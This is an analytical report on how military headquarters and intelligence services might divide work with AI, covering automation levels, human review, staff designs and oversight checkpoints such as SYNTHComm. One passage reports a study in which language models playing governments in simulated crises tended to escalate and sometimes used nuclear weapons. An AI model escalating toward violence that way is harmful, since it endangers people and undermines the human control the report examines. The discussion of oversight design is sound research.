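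People decided faster with the software than without it when it was right. When software that was right 80 per cent of the time made an error, accuracy fell further with all three kinds of decision support than with information alone. When the software was right only 60 per cent of the time, its errors lowered accuracy whichever kind people used. Rovira and colleagues advised designers who can't guarantee reliable decisions to give users information instead, or tools for inspecting the raw data.

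Automating the choice seems riskier when the software is usually right, which is when an organisation would want to use it. Automating the analysis is safer only if the analysis is fairly reliable, because an officer who makes every choice herself still depends on it. The experiment had only 18 participants and one simulated task, so it can't show how large the difference would be in a real headquarters.

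*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment on weapon release in which a computer found and identified the target. Under partial automation, the pilot made the final decision to release the weapon. Participants responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, which is some evidence for leaving release to the pilot on grounds of performance as well as responsibility.

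### Whether the result holds for professionals

Most of these findings come from people with little experience of the work. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments that Onnasch and colleagues collected, and only three experiments used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning argued in 2018 that such a collection couldn't support conclusions about complex work, where systems behave in ways that are hard to predict.

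Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported on licensed nuclear power crews who followed realistic procedures in a full simulator of their plant. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The expected changes in workload and in performance during failures did not appear.

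Several researchers behind the meta-analysis, including Wickens and Onnasch, objected in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the failure in the simulator was a valve that didn't close. The support software kept working, so one would expect good software to help the crew deal with the fault. The awareness test covered which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might also have missed a real effect. The crews' ratings of their own experience did fit the lumberjack effect.

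The objection about the valve is convincing, because an experiment in which the software never fails can't show what happens when it does. But evidence about experts is still missing, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect's relevance to real work is an open question. A headquarters could help answer that question by making its planning software fail during exercises, sometimes by shutting down and sometimes by giving plausible wrong answers.

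### Changing the level during the work

The brigade's settings stay the same all day, even as its workload changes. An officer may be able to study every report on a quiet night but not during a barrage. *Adaptive automation* changes the level of automation as people work. A system can change it at set times, after a critical event, or when an operator's performance or physiological signs suggest overload.

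One purpose of varying the degree of automation is to bring people back into the work from time to time. According to the National Academies, mixing manual and automated periods in experiments has reduced workload, kept operators more engaged and helped them retain their skills. Another is to let the system act when a person can't. US Air Force fighters have a system that takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It has been credited with saving several lives, though it may also make pilots complacent.

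The decision that system automates is unusually easy, because turning away is almost always right when a fighter is seconds from hitting the ground. By contrast, a rise in the number of possible targets doesn't make any particular strike correct.

Intelligence work is closer to the second case. Mobility Engineering's *Dynamically Managing Task Allocation Between Humans and Machines in Surveillance Operations* describes a program that Mary Frame and Alan Boydstun developed for the Air Force Research Laboratory. The program moves tasks between a surveillance analyst and software according to the analyst's performance and physiological signs of workload. Frame and Boydstun tested its decision rules in simulation instead of running a series of experiments with people. The simulations can show how the program would distribute tasks, but they are poor evidence of how an analyst would react if the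 program took away a video feed she was studying.

In *adaptable* automation, the operator changes the level of automation herself, so she can prepare for the change. A 2021 review by Calhoun, cited by the National Academies, found that adaptable automation generally did better than adaptive automation on workload, performance and users' preferences, though there were few studies to compare. Its weakness is that operators may have no time to ask for help when they are busiest and need it most. One remedy is a "playbook" of prepared behaviours. An officer can call a play such as "search the river crossing" to delegate a whole set of steps at once, having agreed beforehand what they involve.

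Using workload as the trigger poses a particular danger in targeting, because a barrage produces the most reports. The machine would gain authority over strikes just when the officers had the least time to notice its mistakes. The brigade could let the software do more sorting and analysis during a barrage but keep the choice at level 3. This would fit the findings of Rovira and colleagues, as long as the analysis remained reliable then. Decisions would queue up, however, and the commander would need to say in advance which targets could wait.

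### When does human review help?

Keeping the choice with people usually means that someone reviews the software's recommendations. A reviewer catches some of the software's errors but also overturns some of its correct recommendations. The following calculation illustrates this with assumed numbers.

Let *e* be the share of outputs that the machine gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *o* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. Without review, the error rate is *e*. With review, it is

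*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*.

The first part is the errors she misses and the second is the errors she introduces. If both kinds of mistake cost the same and review is free, review helps only when the errors she removes outnumber those she adds, so that *ec* > (1 − *e*)*o*. Rearranging this gives

*e* > *o* ÷ (*c* + *o*).

For a reviewer who catches half the errors and overturns 5 per cent of correct outputs, the threshold is 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9 per cent. The table shows the effect of her review on 1,000 outputs from a machine with an error rate below the threshold and from one with an error rate above it.

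| Machine's error rate | Errors before review | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40 | 20 | 48 | 68 |
| 20% | 200 | 100 | 40 | 140 |

The same reviewer who improves the weaker machine's results makes the stronger machine's results worse. An organisation that keeps its review procedure unchanged while its software improves could therefore fail to notice when review starts to do harm. This may explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person tended to reduce performance when the AI alone outperformed the person alone.

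In national security, the two mistakes are rarely equally bad. If letting a machine error through is *k* times as bad as overturning a correct output, the threshold becomes *o* ÷ (*kc* + *o*). If the output is a recommendation to strike, and a wrong strike is ten times as bad as a missed opportunity, the threshold falls to about 1 per cent, so review is worthwhile even with a very accurate machine. If the output is a warning of incoming missiles, and dismissing a real one is ten times as bad as passing on a false one, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. The reviewer should then not be able to block warnings unless at least half of them are false.

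An agency can estimate *c* and *o* by giving reviewers outputs for which it already knows the right answers. It should test them under working conditions, because a reviewer with an hour for each case will catch errors that she would miss in a minute.

### What volume does to review

In another hypothetical case, ten reviewers work 12-hour shifts, for a combined 7,200 minutes a day. The machine errs in 10 per cent of its outputs. The share of errors the reviewers catch is again an assumption, and it falls as they hurry.

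| Outputs per day | Minutes for each | Machine errors | Share caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 5,000 | 1.44 | 500 | 40% | 300 |

The machine produces five times as many outputs, and reviewers miss 15 times as many errors. If they still caught 80 per cent, they would miss 100 errors instead of 300, so the other 200 are due to haste. The level of automation has not changed, since a person still approves every output.

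The reviewers may even do harm. If they overturn 5 per cent of correct outputs, they add 45 errors to the 20 they miss on the slower day, for a total of 65 instead of the machine's 100. On the faster day they add 225 errors to the 300 they miss, for a total of 525, which is more than the 500 there would be without review.

To keep spending 7.2 minutes on each of 5,000 outputs, the agency would need 50 reviewers. It could instead limit the machine to 1,000 outputs a day, but it would lose much of the speed it bought the machine for. Or the ten reviewers could check 1,000 of the 5,000 carefully and let the rest through. If they pick the 1,000 at random, they will see about 100 of the 500 errors and catch 80, so 420 will pass, more than if they had rushed through everything. Checking 1,000 carefully lets fewer errors through than the rushed review only if those 1,000 contain more than half of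 the errors, so the agency would need a good way to predict where its machine goes wrong.

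## How would intelligence analysis and advice to leaders be divided?

Intelligence analysts may wait years to learn whether they were right, while a brigade can often see within minutes whether its shells hit a howitzer. An intelligence service can therefore seldom use error counts to decide how much to automate. Three proposals for dividing analysts' work with AI rely on other criteria.

The US-Australian report *The Future of Intelligence Analysis*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) and its partner, prioritises speed. It examines where AI could get assessments to policymakers sooner without lowering their quality, and recommends that managers plan for the AI models they expect in three to five years.

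The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019) adapts a scheme by the engineer Mary Cummings, in which tasks based on practised skills and written rules suit machines and those that need knowledge and expertise suit people. The more uncertain a task is, the more of it stays with people. The survey offers this as a basis for research, not a plan for building such a system.

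*Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, gives principles but does not assign tasks. Its main tests are whether the technology supports the way analysts actually think and whether the organisation understands how its data came about.

### Through the intelligence cycle

Taken together, the American and Australian proposals would divide the work roughly as follows:

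| Step | What AI would do | What people would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Find questions that several analysts share and suggest topics before an election or summit | Deciding which questions matter |
| Collection | Identify gaps and send requests to collectors | Setting the goal |
| Processing | Translate, sort, file and display material | Rating how useful it is |
| Analysis | Suggest hypotheses and search for evidence | Choosing between hypotheses and explaining what they mean |
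| Dissemination | Draft the report and check its sources and classification | Reviewing the report and answering for it |

Software would gain the most authority in collection. SCSP imagines an analyst asking an AI agent for more data on a foreign military base. The agent would work out what was missing, send requests to the units that manage satellites and intercept signals, and draft cables to guide human collectors in the country. But a satellite that photographs this base can't photograph another at the same time, and a request to a human source may put the source's life at risk. A service could let the agent search existing files but require a person's approval before the agent requests new collection.

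Under all the proposals, software would do much of the processing, but they leave open how much it should filter out. In the National Academies' scheme, software learns from an analyst's searches and ratings, then brings her material she is likely to want. It also alerts two analysts when their investigations overlap. Practitioners at SCSP's workshops warned that such a filter could be too precise. Analysts become experts partly by reading marginally relevant reports, which teach them their subject's background and sometimes reveal an undervalued connection. A filter trained on a senior analyst's ratings might serve her well but deprive her junior colleagues of the kind of reading that helped her learn to judge reports.

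Organisations also have to decide when software should show an analyst its results. The National Academies cite research in which interruptions did the most harm when they broke into complex work, came at an awkward point or forced a switch to a different subject. Software should therefore alert her immediately to signs of an attack, but hold routine findings until she reaches a natural break.

A more basic problem with processing, according to Dstl, is that cleaning data can remove the information needed to interpret it. In its example, a police officer who gives a verbal warning may prevent a crime without creating a record, so crime statistics partly measure police decisions. Intercepts could mislead an intelligence service in the same way. If the service listens to one army unit far more than another, software may wrongly report that the first unit is more active.

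### Should AI support method or intuition?

The proposals differ most on analysis. SCSP wants AI to help with structured analytic techniques, which require analysts to set out their reasoning. In one of them, the analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst tests several explanations against the same evidence to see which is most consistent with it. Analysts often skip such techniques because they take too long, and software could do much of the comparison.

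Dstl accepts that AI is easier to design for structured methods than for intuition, but sees this as a reason for caution. Richards Heuer, the CIA author whose work shaped these methods, saw them as a correction to fast, intuitive thinking. Dstl replies that experienced people in emergencies often recognise a situation as similar to an earlier one, imagine what would happen if they acted as before, and then act. Technology that constantly corrects an analyst's supposed biases could replace healthy scepticism with paralysing self-doubt.

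The case for intuition is strongest where feedback is frequent. A firefighter sees within minutes whether her judgment was right, and she attends many fires. An analyst tracking enemy patrols may get similar practice. But someone who studies a foreign leader's willingness to go to war may see only two or three relevant decisions in a career, which gives her little chance to learn which of her hunches to trust. Dstl itself distinguishes between puzzles, such as where an enemy's tanks are, and mysteries, such as a country's foreign policy in ten years' time. The case for intuition is weak for many of the mysteries because analysts get so little feedback on them.

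Participants in SCSP's workshops thought that AI could not yet find new connections and explain their meaning, and that people should keep this work for now. They were judging the models of late 2023 and early 2024, so a service that allocated tasks on this basis would need to keep retesting newer models. Dstl's concern about how analysts think, however, would remain even if the models became much better.

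### Analytic standards and machine drafts

Intelligence Community Directive 206 requires American intelligence reports to cite their sources. Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of those sources, explain how uncertain their judgments are, separate information from assumptions and consider alternative explanations. It also defines terms of probability numerically, with "roughly even chance" meaning 45 to 55 per cent and "likely" meaning 55 to 80 per cent. SCSP says the output of language models must meet these directives too.

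A machine draft can appear to meet analytic standards when it doesn't. Suppose a model writes that a country is "likely" to attack within a month and cites two reports. Both reports may exist, but one may not support the claim, or both may come from the same informant. The model may also have used "likely" because the word is common in such sentences, without estimating the probability at between 55 and 80 per cent. An analyst can check the citations after reading the draft, but to check the probability she needs her own estimate, preferably made beforehand.

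An AI model can list five alternative explanations in seconds, which should help analysts who have become attached to one. But in the National Academies' scheme, the software searches for evidence for and against the hypotheses that analysts rate highest, and the analyst picks one before the software drafts the report. If a hypothesis started with a low rating, the software would search little and find little evidence about it, so its rating would probably stay low. An intelligence service could prevent this by reserving some of the searching for low-rated hypotheses.

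When nobody can explain how a model reached a conclusion, SCSP suggests treating the AI as a source. Analysts would judge its reliability by its past performance, as they do with human informants, spot-check its inputs and look for corroboration. This is sensible, but it conflicts with SCSP's recommendation that agencies prepare to update their models several times a year. Unlike an informant with a ten-year record, an updated model is no longer the same source and may fail in new ways, so the service would have to test each version again before relying on the old one's record.

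An AI source may also repeat what other sources have already reported. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 25 per cent, or odds of 1 to 3. She then receives a report that is three times as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if it isn't. The odds become 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. If she counts an AI summary of that report as a second source, she triples the odds again, to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. Her assessment goes from "roughly even chance" to "likely" without any new information.

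SCSP also expects AI to reduce layers of management review, since analysts could use it to check their own sourcing and reasoning before submitting a draft. Participants from intelligence agencies said review is slow but also a core function, because supervisors use it to train their staff. Cutting a layer that only corrects style would do little harm, but it would be riskier to cut the one where someone asks why the analyst believes her main source, especially if the software that checks the draft also wrote it and is likely to miss the same errors.

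Afroogh and colleagues' arrangement for complex, dangerous tasks, in which people lead and the AI criticises, would be safer here. The REASON programme at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US intelligence agencies' research arm, develops software to suggest overlooked evidence and point out weaknesses in analysts' drafts. This saves less time than automatic drafting, but the analyst has to form a view before she sees the software's output.

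Technologists and practitioners at the workshops also disagreed about letting policymakers question an AI directly about finished intelligence. The technologists saw this as a natural extension of search. The practitioners objected that each answer would be new analysis and should meet the same standards as a report, but no editor would have read it. A minister who asks whether an attack is likely might receive an answer that merges two assessments and omits the doubts in both. One compromise would be to let the software show passages from approved reports but not compose new judgments.

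### What forecasting tests show

Forecasting is one part of analysis where researchers can compare people with machines, because the outcomes eventually become known. The usual measure is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower scores are better. For a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 80 per cent scores (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08 if the event occurs and 1.28 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.5.

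IARPA used forecasting questions of this kind in its Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in which research teams built systems that combined human and machine forecasts. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin et al., 2023) describes one of these systems, SAGE. Over eight months, 1,085 users made forecasts on 398 real questions. Some users could see a machine's forecast, while others saw only historical data. SAGE then combined the human and machine forecasts, giving more weight to recent forecasts and skilled forecasters and correcting for overconfidence.

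The combined system was more accurate than a comparison group that had no machine forecasts. Skilled forecasters who saw the machine's predictions also did better than those who saw only the data. This is encouraging evidence for sharing the work, particularly because neither side had to approve the other's answer. If an analyst's forecast is 60 per cent and a model's is 30 per cent, a system that gives her forecast twice the weight reports 50 per cent, and she doesn't have to decide whether to defer to the model.

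However, the main comparison was with people working without machine forecasts. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis showed that a combination of the two can beat people alone and still lose to the machine alone. The users were also members of the public, who had no secret sources and no minister waiting for an answer. The machine forecasts were extrapolated from past data, which is easier to do for an oil price than for a leader's intentions.

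Evidence from serving analysts is harder to get. Dstl tried controlled experiments and found them less useful than it had hoped, because the armed forces could spare few participants and nobody could know what would have happened after a different decision. It recommends trying tools in real work, asking users what they think and measuring how demanding they find their tasks. These methods can reveal that analysts dislike a tool, but not whether it makes their assessments more accurate, and Dstl acknowledges that people may misjudge their own performance. A service could add a small forecasting test to such trials by having analysts record probabilities, with and without the tool, for events whose outcomes will be known within months.

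### AI and the decision to go to war

Political leaders receive the results of this work, and a mistake can do the most harm when they are deciding whether to start a war. *Computer says, "war"?* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces a collection of research on how AI might affect that decision. The paper distinguishes automated self-defence, in which a machine's response could start a war, from decision-support systems that advise leaders.

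They argue that more direct use of AI in such decisions is "imminent and inevitable", because governments already use it in intelligence, fear falling behind their rivals and face companies eager to sell it. They admit that this is speculative. Their reasons make wider use likely but don't show how much weight a president would give to a machine's advice.

Erskine and Miller sort the dangers into four "complications", one of which is that machines displace the human judgment on which deterrence depends. When governments try to predict how adversaries will respond to threats, they assume that the people on the other side feel fear, show restraint and understand signals. In a scenario by Ashley Deeks, an autonomous underwater vehicle fails to recognise a warning shot as a warning, which contributes to an escalation into war. A decision-support system could cause a slower version of this error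 if it interpreted a military exercise as preparation for an attack and leaders accepted that interpretation.

People who use these systems may also defer to the output through automation bias and gradually lose the skill to judge for themselves, including on moral questions. Contributors to the collection disagree about how far this would go. Renic argues that reliance on such systems would stop leaders from developing the moral and political wisdom to ask the right questions about war. Vold thinks the systems could improve judgment by narrowing the options, helping commanders to picture a situation and compensating for fatigue. Both could be right about different uses. An exhausted adviser can judge better if software reminds her of facts she has forgotten, but she gets less practice in judging if it recommends an option.

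A third complication is opacity. A government that goes to war has to justify its decision to its citizens and to other states, but ministers may be unable to give their actual reasons if a system that nobody can explain was central to the decision. Investigators would also find it harder to hold anyone responsible, because the minutes and memos they rely on might not record how the advice arose. Logan proposes borrowing from the rules of evidence in international criminal law, which can support findings of responsibility even when records are incomplete.

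Finally, Erskine and Davis argue that embedding AI throughout a government could reduce its capacity to learn from outside criticism and so weaken its restraint in using force. Existing rivalries between agencies could also affect the advice leaders receive. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, and Erskine and Miller expect different agencies to use their own systems. During a crisis, a president might then receive conflicting AI assessments, or a single compromise that hides their disagreement. In either case, a human would be in the loop but unable to tell how the advice was produced.

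Erskine and Miller trace much of the risk to the belief that language models deliberate, when in their view the models only predict text. Their concern about deference would hold even if models did deliberate, because leaders would also be tempted to stop checking a better reasoner, and its rarer mistakes would be harder to notice. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) provides some direct evidence about the advice itself. Rivera and colleagues had language models play governments in simulated crises, and the models tended to escalate and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. But those models are now several generations old, and playing a government differs from advising one.

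### Groupthink and bad advice that nobody can disprove

*Groupthink* is the tendency of a group to suppress doubts for the sake of agreement. AI could make it worse by appearing to add an independent judgement. A junior official who doubts the case for war already has to contradict her minister. If the software's output supports the minister, she also has to explain why her judgement should outweigh that of a system that has processed every report. And if three ministries use the same underlying model, their agreement may look like corroboration when it largely reflects the output of that one model.

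*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) explains why experience often fails to correct bad advice. When an enemy breaks a code, it reads the messages and acts on them, so the failure can come to light. But if a government strikes first after software classifies troop movements as preparation for an attack, nobody can observe whether the attack would have come. The government can't tell whether accepting the advice was overreliance or calibrated reliance, so leaders and developers learn little from the outcome.

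A government can check some of what the software reports. It can find out whether troops were where the software placed them, even if it can't check what they were about to do. Similarly, inspectors could establish after the 2003 invasion of Iraq that the expected stockpiles of banned weapons weren't there. Keeping such factual claims separate from the recommendation would at least let the government learn which parts of the system to trust.

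### Proposed remedies

Müller and colleagues focus on the *integrators*, the staff who fit a system into an organisation and link its developers with its users. They may be project managers, lawyers or specialists in how people use machines. To show what can go wrong without integrators, Müller and colleagues cite the American officials who discussed a coming operation in Yemen on the messaging app Signal and accidentally included a journalist. The encryption worked, but one official's phone had stored the wrong number under a contact's name. Integrators for a war-advice system would similarly have to check more than the model's accuracy, such as whether a minister understands that "70 per cent" is the chance of an attack this month, not this year.

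Other remedies concern leaders and their advisers. One proposal in Erskine and Miller's collection is to train decision-makers to recognise the limits of AI and to reorganise their institutions to encourage dissent. Efforts to encourage dissent predate AI. *The Good Operation*, a 2018 handbook the British defence ministry wrote in response to the official inquiry into the Iraq war, tells staff that anyone may challenge a plan. It recommends red teams, groups whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. A red team could also remove a doubtful source, or assume that the enemy was bluffing, and see whether an AI's recommendation changed.

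A challenge is useful only if it is well founded. In 1976, outside experts known as Team B disputed the CIA's estimates of Soviet power and influenced later assessments, but many of their claims turned out to be exaggerated. Governments would need to record how often red teams are right, as they would for the software. Challenge also takes time, which leaders may lack in a crisis, so it is best to question a system's assumptions before anyone needs its advice.

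Sienknecht proposes an advisory AI oversight body and "proxy responsibility", under which designated people agree to answer for decisions that couldn't otherwise be attributed to an individual. This would discourage people from blaming the machine, but it could also give a leader someone else to blame. The designated people would need access to the system and the standing to object before the decision, or they would be answering for something they couldn't influence.

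## How would a military headquarters be reorganised around AI?

A commander can't follow every enemy unit, fuel convoy and damaged bridge, so armies give her a staff whose officers each track some of them. Their basic product, according to War on the Rocks, is the *running estimate*, in which a staff section keeps turning new information into conclusions the commander can use. For example, a logistics section might conclude from a list of fuel deliveries that the brigade can advance for two days before it has to stop. The US Army has found that staffs often present the information and leave out the conclusion. If software can keep these estimates up to date, a headquarters may need fewer officers, or different ones.

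### The staff since Napoleon

*Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025) traces the modern staff to the French Revolution, when reforms inspired by Paul Thiébault led to the general staff that helped Napoleon plan quickly and coordinate large forces on the move. Prussia made it a permanent institution in the nineteenth century, and militaries adapted it to mass armies and coalitions during the world wars.

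NATO and US headquarters still divide their work by function into numbered sections. J1 handles personnel, J2 intelligence, J3 current operations, J4 logistics and J5 future plans. J6 to J9 cover communications, training, budgets and relations with civilians.

This division of labour prevents chaos, but it also makes headquarters grow. A new specialty such as cyber or space operations brings expertise, but its officers have to coordinate with every existing section. Nine sections form 36 pairs that may need to reconcile their work, and a tenth adds nine more pairs.

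Large headquarters are also easy to find and hit. In Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures*, Jensen cites the "Graveyard of Command Posts" in Ukraine, where Russian headquarters that stayed in one place became targets for artillery, missiles and drones.

### Three designs for a staff with AI agents

Jensen works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, and Strohmeyer at Scale AI, which supplies AI to the US military. They propose three staff designs in which AI agents do much of the drafting and comparing. Each borrows from a sociologist's account of how people produce knowledge together.

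The *Networked Staff* keeps the functional sections but makes them smaller and gives each one an AI agent. A few intelligence officers work with their agent to predict what the enemy might do. That agent passes its results directly to the agent for artillery and missiles, which suggests where to look for targets, checks ammunition stocks and drafts a fire plan. Officers review what the agents infer before it reaches the commander.

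The *Relational Staff* replaces most staff sections with teams of AI agents called *netdoms*. Each netdom covers every function and can produce a complete plan in seconds. A human "switcher", probably the commander, gives the netdoms their tasks and compares the results. She might ask one for a defence that channels the enemy into artillery fire and another for an early attack that disrupts the enemy's preparations. She could also have one netdom look for weaknesses in another's plan.

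The *Adaptive Staff* is organised around the planning process rather than staff functions. Suppose the commander wants to defend a ridgeline and a river. A small staff develops courses of action with a planning agent, adding historical cases and defensive tactics. Operations agents then adjust these courses of action as supplies, readiness and the enemy's likely routes change, and feed the results back into the planning. Officers continue to direct the plan, which is never final.

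| Design | Number of people | What they do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | Most | Review the output for one function each | The links between agents break, or review slows the work |
| Relational | Fewest | Set tasks and choose between complete plans | The switcher asks the wrong questions, or the enemy kills her |
| Adaptive | In between | Guide continuous planning and revision | Revisions overwhelm the officers, or agents delay while waiting for updates |

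People can catch different mistakes in each design. A logistics officer in the Networked Staff reviews only fuel, so she could notice that an estimate is too high. A switcher in the Relational Staff sees several finished plans and can reject a bad concept, but she may never examine the fuel estimate they all share.

### How strong was the comparison?

Jensen and Strohmeyer compared the designs in three campaigns from Chinese military doctrine. In a joint blockade, China cuts Taiwan's sea and air links. In a joint firepower strike, it uses precision weapons against high-value targets such as command centres and supply hubs. In a joint landing, amphibious, airborne and special forces seize ground from which a larger force can fight. China would also jam, hack and deceive its opponent's headquarters, so a staff that depended on constant data would be vulnerable.

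The study put more than 200 texts on doctrine, staff history and the three sociologists into Donovan, Scale AI's platform. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude then used this material to work out what each staff might look like, list its strengths and weaknesses, and assess it against the Chinese campaigns. Three workshops, with about ten experienced officers in each, discussed the results. The language models also scored the designs:

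| Scenario | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Firepower strike | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Published overall average | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

Jensen and Strohmeyer prefer the Adaptive Staff because constant revision suits a war in which the enemy keeps disrupting the plan. It also gives the enemy no single set of targets whose loss would stop the staff's work. They see a case for the Relational Staff early in a blockade, when a person's restraint could prevent escalation, as the restraint of Soviet submarine commanders did in the Cuban Missile Crisis.

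The Adaptive Staff's published overall average is 4.39, but its three scenario scores average 4.23. The overall averages for the Networked and Relational staffs do match their scenario scores. An overall average of 4.39 would require a landing score of about 4.70, which would have beaten the Relational Staff, so at least one figure seems to be wrong. Jensen writes in Defense One that the Adaptive Staff did better "in each case", which contradicts the study's landing result. The Adaptive Staff still comes first overall with 4.23, but its lead is smaller.

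A more serious problem is that the study never had a staff of any design plan or fight an operation. Language models helped to devise the designs and then graded them. Each design received 90 scores, and the differences between designs were statistically significant, but this shows only that the models' preferences were fairly consistent, as one person's repeated scores would also be. The models didn't score the existing staff either, so the scores can't support the study's claim that smaller staffs produced more workable options faster than large traditional ones.

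*Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, CSIS's summary of Jensen and Strohmeyer's study, acknowledges support from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes military AI. In the full study, Jensen and Strohmeyer call their results illustrative and recommend several years of wargames with competing staff designs. The study's designs are best read as hypotheses to test in those games.

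### SYNTHComm and compulsory checks

A headquarters with agents also has to decide when the agents must stop and wait for a person. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, an essay published by the US National Defense University, propose a model called Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm. It represents their own views and isn't official doctrine. They begin with five levels of autonomy and the form of human engagement that each requires:

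| Level | What the AI does | Main danger | What people must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data and makes recommendations | Overconfidence in the output | Interpret and check it |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and shapes courses of action | Options narrow before anyone deliberates | Question the assumptions |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | People watch passively | Intervene at set points and hold compulsory reviews |
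| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within an approved mission | Responsibility becomes unclear | Build limits and accountability into the system |
| 5. High | Directs itself in complex surroundings | Escalation and loss of command | Test it beforehand and restrict its use |

Annett and Giordano argue that risk rises when human engagement weakens, not simply because autonomy increases. On this view, an officer who copies every recommendation from a level 1 tool could be more dangerous than a team that closely supervises a level 3 system. They think AI weakens engagement partly by speeding up staff work, which removes the pauses in which someone could reflect or object.

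SYNTHComm requires a person's approval whenever a decision crosses a defined escalation threshold. A headquarters might let AI agents reroute supply trucks on their own but require the commander's approval before they issue any order to fire across a border. The model also requires transparent outputs, so that the commander can see which reports and assumptions led to the proposed order, and a decision log that investigators can audit later.

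The headquarters can adjust AI autonomy to suit the mission. High-risk decisions need more human involvement, while urgent ones can use more autonomy with safeguards. But the decision to respond to an apparent missile attack is both high-risk and urgent, and the model has no rule for choosing between the two approaches. Each headquarters must also set its own thresholds, which is the hardest part of the design.

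Annett and Giordano report no test of SYNTHComm. They say that in surveillance units' early experience with decision-support systems, options narrowed before human review, but they give no figures. Research on the lumberjack effect offers them some support, since people who made the choices themselves seemed to cope better when automation failed. But autonomy is hard to separate from engagement in that research, because more automation usually went with lower awareness. A fair test would keep the software the same, add the checkpoints for half of the staffs, and measure the errors caught and the time lost.

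Even if a checkpoint guarantees that an officer presses a button, she may not have thought about the order. The definition of meaningful involvement is also loose enough to include control through "upstream design authority", so a level 5 system might qualify because engineers and officials set its limits months before it acted.

### Why trust in the organisation is hardest to build

A headquarters might adopt a sound design and still not use it. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, identifies five things that people need to trust to an appropriate degree: the decision to use AI for a given purpose, the data, the way the system processes it, the output, and the organisation around the system. It treats overall trust as the product of the five, so zero trust in any one means zero overall. The paper offers no scale for measuring trust, but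 the idea explains why officers can leave an accurate program unused if they think nobody should be using AI for that job.

They argue that trust in the organisation is the hardest kind to build. A demonstration may be enough to build trust in a single machine. When the French army began to pack parachutes by machine, its parachute regiments lost confidence in the parachutes. The army restored their trust by making the machine's supervisor jump with a parachute chosen at random.

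No comparable demonstration exists for a new headquarters, which would change who sees information first, how much authority junior officers have and which posts lead to promotion. The senior officers who would have to approve these changes rose through the existing structure. Armies also gain relevant experience slowly, because they fight rarely and the effects of a command decision may take a long time to appear.

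Britain's Standing Joint Force Headquarters once replaced the traditional numbered sections with four functions (understand, design, operate and enable), but later returned to the familiar structure. That structure proved weak in Joint Protector, a 2021 exercise that used AI decision-support tools. The headquarters started in a form meant for intense combat, but the exercise involved hostile acts short of war, and it had to adapt to work better with other agencies.

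The exercise didn't compare the two structures under the same conditions, so it can't show that the four functions were better. But it supports Balis and O'Neill's view that no single headquarters design will suit every operation. The Relational Staff's high score in the landing scenario also supports this view, though the evidence is much weaker.

### The Air Force experiments at Nellis

The US Air Force has given the same planning problems to both officers and software. In 2025 it ran three experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), with a unit based at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada.

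In DASH 2, participants planned how to strike a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. Officers produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the AI plans wouldn't have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The companies had only two weeks to build the tools. The Air Force's account, published by Air University, says the software was as accurate as people, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent.

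Suppose an officer needs three valid plans and can check each machine plan in two minutes. If 70 per cent are valid and she catches every flaw, she has to check about 3 ÷ 0.7 = 4.3 plans on average, which takes nearly nine minutes. That is still faster than the 16 minutes needed to write three plans, but she spends almost all of the time checking. An officer who skips the checks gets three plans in eight seconds, but about three in ten plans produced this way are flawed.

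The best-known result comes from DASH 3, in September 2025. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the Air Force's own account. Six companies and one Air Force team tested tools with American, Canadian and British personnel on problems such as long-range strikes and moving aircraft to a new base. The AI systems generated courses of action in under a minute, and the Air Force judged 97 per cent of the best tool's plans "viable and tactically valid". People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

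Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work, qualified the results in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The company behind the 97 per cent result had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written material into a form its software could use. The participants were mostly trained for air operations, but they had one hour to solve problems that also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. The organisers deliberately put them under stress.

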